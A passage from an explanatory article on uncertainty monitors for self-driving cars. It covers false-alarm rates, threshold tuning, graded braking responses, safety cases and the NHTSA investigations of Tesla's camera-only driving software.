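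SelfOracle's own figures already include smoothing. At the 1% setting, 0.2% of the three-second stretches in sunshine contained a false alarm. An hour has 1,200 such stretches, so that is about 2.4 false alarms an hour. At the 5% setting, it is about 55 an hour.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how often the car fails. In SelfOracle's tests, the cars had roughly 45 failures per hour of driving in changed conditions. A car on sale must fail far less often. If it would leave the road once in 1,000 hours and the monitor ran at the 1% setting, the monitor would raise about 2,400 false alarms in that time and have a 56% chance of predicting the one real failure. Only about one alarm in 4,300 would be right, so a driver would soon learn to ignore the monitor, even though it is no worse than in the simulator.

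Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours means allowing only one per 36 million images. A developer can use a fitted gamma curve to find the threshold for any such rate, but the curve is reliable only where there are data. Stocco and Calzana's training set had 124,638 images, or about three hours of driving, too few to show what happens once in 36 million images. Even with an intended rate of 1%, SelfOracle had a false alarm in 0.2% of sunny stretches and DeepRoad in 4.0%, though both used the same method to set the threshold.

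### Setting a threshold without examples of failure

Stocco and Calzana also tried a version of SelfOracle that predicts each image from the preceding ones. It separated stretches before a failure from other stretches about as well as the best version, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.924. But at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of the failures and raised no false alarms in sunshine. The threshold was evidently much too high, but they could find that out only after seeing the failures.

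Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much such knowledge is worth. They used small photographs with one label each, 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and nine threats, including blur, brightness, new classes and deliberate attacks. The monitor's task was to reject wrong predictions. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

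- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

The thresholds were best when the tuning set contained only ordinary images and the coming threat. Adding the eight other threats made them worse. If the coming threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone was the better choice. Dang and colleagues explain that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores too widely. It includes strange images that the network gets right and near-normal ones that it gets wrong, so the best threshold for the whole mixture does not suit any one part of it.

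This advice depends on what the developer optimises. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines precision (the share of rejected predictions that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects). In 116 of 864 trials, this led to a threshold that rejected everything. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions are wrong. Rejecting all of them gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, so F1 is 75%. A more selective monitor that rejects 40 of the wrong predictions and 10 of the correct ones gets only 73%. They therefore also used

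g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. Rejecting everything gives a specificity of zero and so a g-mean of zero, while the selective monitor gets 71%.

The results suggest that a car manufacturer should collect labelled examples of each kind of weather it expects and tune for each separately. Taylor and colleagues also found that object detectors needed separate thresholds for clear days and nights to stay within a limit on missed objects. Without foggy images, adding snow and darkness to the tuning set is unlikely to produce a good threshold for fog. However, Dang and colleagues tested image classifiers and have not yet extended the tests to object detection.

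A g-mean also gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. When failures occur once in 1,000 hours, even a specificity of 99% produces hundreds of false alarms an hour, so manufacturers also have to set a limit on alarms per hour.

### What the car does with an alarm

One way to make false alarms less costly is to react mildly to a weak alarm. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, extended the SelfOracle approach with three levels of response:

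| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.059 | Warn the driver that the car is leaving its lane |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
| Above 0.069 | Also brake to a stop, then hand over to the driver |

The tests used the same three steering networks and the same simulator. The system's best version predicted between 80% and 93% of the failures, and its responses prevented 88% to 91% of those it predicted. Multiplying the two rates for each network shows that the system prevented 85%, 73% and 71% of all failures. Prevented failures are better evidence of timely warnings than correct predictions alone, because they show that the car had time to react.

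Hussain and colleagues chose the three ranges after observing the errors at which the simulated cars began to drift and crash. This required examples of failure, which a manufacturer would not have for unexpected conditions. Between 60% and 74% of the alarms were false. The tests counted collisions and lane departures but did not measure the danger that needless stops create for traffic behind.

In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars, though the investigation was not about warning scores. NHTSA closed it on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

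The driving software could also receive the uncertainty as an input and learn how to respond to it, instead of having fixed responses. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* with a program that learns by trial and error. In the CARLA simulator, the program had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind cars that kept braking. It could only accelerate or brake. It earned points for speed and for reaching the end, and lost points for colliding or taking too long.

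Grabowsky and colleagues trained three programs that saw the road as a small map from above. They made the map faulty by deleting the car in front, the car behind or several cars. One program trained with a correct map, one with a faulty map, and one with a faulty map plus a message listing exactly which cars might be missing. The message was never wrong, so it was better than any real uncertainty score. In the mixed test, the map switched between correct and faulty during the drive.

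| Training | Finished, correct map | Finished, mixed test | Time spent braking, mixed test | Average gap to car in front, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 85% | 0% | 22% | 23 m |
| Faulty map, no message | 70% | 58% | 70% | 38 m |
| Faulty map with message | 60% | 33% | 57% | 29 m |

Training with a faulty map made the program keep a larger gap, even when the map was correct. The program that also received the message drove about a third faster in the mixed test and adjusted its distance when the message changed. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that this informed program adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster while taking account of risk. But it finished less often than the uninformed program in all five tests, by 25 percentage points in the mixed test. Its shorter average driving time is also partly misleading, because a collision ends the drive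 early.

The informed program also earned about 16% fewer points in the mixed test. Extra information cannot harm a perfectly trained program, which could ignore the message, so this program probably hadn't learned to use the message well after two million training steps. Each result comes from one trained program and 60 test drives, so another training run might turn out differently. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate uncertainty signal doesn't make a car safer by itself. Software that earns points for speed may use the signal to drive faster whenever its perception seems reliable.

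### The monitor's place in a safety case

Manufacturers can also use a monitor to check whether the car is still in its operational design domain, the conditions for which they have tested it. This is easier than predicting a particular crash because conditions such as fog often last for minutes, so the monitor has many images in which to recognise them. If a monitor missed 8% of foggy images and the misses were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be about 1 in 2,000. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a monitor that fails on thin fog will probably fail on most images of the same road.

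Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show what a check of this kind misses. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the images do cover, because of how its developers trained it. A monitor that checks only the limits of the domain would react to the Chinese sign but miss both European problems. A novelty score might detect the rare sign. The car needs a score that responds to errors on familiar images to detect the sign that the network failed to learn.

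Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to argue that it is safe enough. This structured argument, called a safety case, is backed by documented evidence and is valid for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers work out how each part of the system could contribute to an accident and derive requirements for that part. For example, a requirement for a pedestrian detector might limit the share of pedestrians it misses when visibility is above 100 metres. Independent testers then check whether the detector meets the requirement.

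The evidence is valid only while its assumptions hold, so a monitor has to check them on the road. In this example, it would have to recognise visibility below 100 metres, and the safety case would need evidence that it does so reliably. According to Hodge and colleagues, the manufacturer also needs a plan for alarms that specifies what the car does immediately, how engineers assess the alarm's significance and how they correct the cause. The system should record every violation of its requirements, because a violation can invalidate the safety case even if nobody is hurt.

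Recorded warnings are useful even when they come too late to help the car that raised them. If cars across a fleet report high uncertainty on the same stretch of road each evening, engineers can label images from that stretch and retrain the network, or exclude the road from the system's operating domain.

### The investigation into Tesla

The software Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving requires a driver to supervise it, so a warning has to reach a person who can act on it. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with this software after four crashes in poor visibility, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency 新华社.

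By July 2026, NHTSA's investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report that cites the American site Electrek. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. The investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

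On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due 12 August. One concerned an internal Tesla document about radar. NHTSA thinks the document may show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone. Tesla began removing the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and has relied on cameras alone in those models since then. Radar can measure the distance to a car that fog hides from a camera, so it could also reveal an obstacle that the camera network misses with high confidence.

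The investigation also covers the warning itself. 快科技 reports that in 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver watching the road may take several seconds to notice a silent yellow symbol. In the milder simulated weather, the best monitors predicted only 70% to 79% of failures three seconds ahead.
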